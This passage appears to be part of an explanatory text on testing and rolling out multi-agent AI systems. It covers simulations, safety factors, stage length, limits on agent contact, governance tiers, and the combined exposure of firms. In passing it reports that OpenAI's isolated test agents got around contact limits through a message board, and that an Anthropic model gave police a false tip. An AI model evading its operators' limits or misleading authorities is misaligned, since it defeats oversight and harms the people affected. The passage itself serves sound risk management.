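Simulations let an operator study full exposure before anybody is at risk. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) recommend simple simulations first, then realistic tests in isolation, a limited pilot, and full deployment with monitoring. They warn that a pilot may have more human supervision than the final system, and that the extra supervision can hide coordination problems.

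In the simulations they describe, real agents act in a virtual environment. The operator can add agents until the group's behaviour changes abruptly, break a communication channel, or insert a faulty agent. The operator needs to repeat each test many times because the same starting conditions can lead to different outcomes. The agents should have the same instructions and tools as in the real deployment, since a new tool or different wording can change how the whole group behaves.

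Large simulations usually require shortcuts that make them less realistic, such as the table of choices that replaced the language model in the largest naming games. Reid and colleagues also point out that short tests can miss behaviour that develops as agents adapt to one another. Even a detailed simulation that looks realistic may be hard to match to a particular deployment.

To allow for such errors, they suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor. If 2% of simulated runs fail and the factor is 5, the operator should plan for 10%. This is sensible for a failure that the simulation reproduces. But if no simulated run fails, any factor gives zero, so the operator should at least multiply the upper limit from the rule of three instead. After 300 clean runs, that limit is 1%, which a factor of 5 raises to 5%.

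The operator can use the rollout to check the simulation. Before each stage, the operator records the simulation's predictions for error rates, queue lengths and recovery times, then compares them with what happens. Reid and colleagues advise investigating any disagreement before moving on. Accurate predictions at 5% and 10% don't show that the simulation is right about a threshold at 25%. The operator can test that by recreating a past outage in the simulation and checking whether it fails in the same way.

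### Longer stages and limits on contact

None of these measurements will help if the stage ends before the harm appears. Each stage should last longer than the harm takes to develop and be noticed. Margins at German petrol stations took about a year to start rising, and Anthropic took 72 days to discover that its model had given the police a false tip.

Delays can also grow as the rollout approaches a threshold. At 24% exposure, R in the office-agent example is 0.96, and a burst of 100 cases would take about 113 rounds to shrink to one, or more than two years if a round takes a week. An operator who held the stage for a month would see the number of cases change slowly and could not easily tell whether the habit was dying out.

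For harm that depends on a rare event, such as a major outage, a drill is usually more practical than a longer stage.

Operators can also limit how much agents interact, which may keep the whole population below a threshold. If the operator lets each office agent pass notes to only two others instead of ten, R at full release is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the habit can't sustain itself. For the overloaded server, limiting retries to 10% of normal traffic would keep the load during a fault at or below 770 requests a second, whatever the exposure share.

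These limits let an operator change how much agents interact without changing the number of agents. The operator could release the agents to everyone with a limit of two contacts each, then raise the limit to three in a few regions and measure the result. Raising the limit is a new release and needs its own stages, even though the software hasn't changed.

Limits make agents less useful. Agents may also find ways around them, as OpenAI's isolated test agents did with their message board, so the operator has to measure how much contact actually takes place.

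### Who can apply these measures

An operator can vary exposure, close a region or limit contact only among agents it controls. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when agents belong to different organisations. The Gradient Institute prepared the report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which published it on 10 August 2026. The report doesn't commit the government to any action.

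The report divides deployments into three tiers according to the rules that all the interacting agents share:

- **Singular governance:** one organisation controls every agent, as when a company uses several agents to handle its own insurance claims.
- **Federated governance:** several organisations agree to common rules, as sellers do in an online marketplace.
- **Open environments:** agents meet on public infrastructure that nobody governs as a whole, and any common standards are voluntary.

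Under singular governance, one organisation can test the whole system and stop it. Under federated governance, no participant can do this alone, but shared rules can require joint tests, delays before transactions take effect, and monitoring across all participants. In open environments, Reid and colleagues write, "failures appear at population scale", and no single operator can halt a failure that spreads through shared infrastructure. An organisation can still restrict its own agents, treat other agents as untrusted, or stay out of the environment.

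A company may enter a less governed tier without deciding to, for example if it builds a customer service agent for human callers and some customers start sending their own agents. It will then be dealing with agents it has never tested and can't control. Reid and colleagues interviewed companies in mid-2026 and found that organisations rarely connected agents deliberately. Most used them internally or gave them narrow tasks, so there is still time to build shared monitoring before connected agents become common.

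### Ten cautious firms

Suppose a million people use the same booking site, and ten firms each give an agent to a random 5% of them. Each firm is running a cautious stage, but together they have released 500,000 agents, as many as one firm would at a 50% stage. About 40% of the site's users have at least one agent.

If harm depends on the total number of agents, with 1 + 50p events per 10,000 tasks at exposure p, a firm that considers only its own 5% exposure expects a rate of 3.5. The actual rate is 26 because the firms' combined exposure is 50%. No firm chose that level, broke its own rules or made an arithmetic mistake.

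A threshold makes the problem worse. In the server example, the service could not recover from a fault once more than about 21% of traffic came from the new version. Suppose each firm's agents produce 5% of the traffic and retry in the same way. The service recovers with four firms but not with five. With ten firms, six have to withdraw before the service can recover by itself. A firm that reverses its release alone will see almost no improvement and may conclude that its agents were not to blame.

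The combined exposure is smaller if each firm has its own customers. At a 5% stage, ten firms with 100,000 customers each would have 50,000 agents in total, or 5% of their million customers. But each firm would still control only a tenth of the total exposure, and competition may push them all to expand at about the same time.

The firms' products may also be less independent than they look. Many could use the same commercial model, and Reid and colleagues note that a firm can't see which model its counterparties use unless shared rules require them to disclose it. Different models can also make the same mistakes. In a study of more than 350 language models that Reid and colleagues cite, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

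Other firms' releases also distort the measurements described above. Suppose all ten firms expand together from 0 to 5% and then to 10% of the site's users, and the harm rate rises from 1 to 26 and then to 51. A firm that attributes the whole increase to its own agents will predict a rate of 501 when it reaches all users. If that firm stays at 5% while the others expand, it will see the harm rate rise even though it has changed nothing.

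If agents identify themselves, the booking site could solve part of this by counting them and giving each firm a share of an overall limit. It could also ask the firms to expand one at a time, so that each could measure its own effect. A developer whose model runs many of the agents might also notice the total, because all their requests reach its servers. On the open web, nobody can make the firms take turns. Reid and colleagues warn that an organisation whose agents limit their use of a shared resource will quickly lose out to others whose agents don't, so a firm that stops at 5% may just leave more seats for its competitors' agents.
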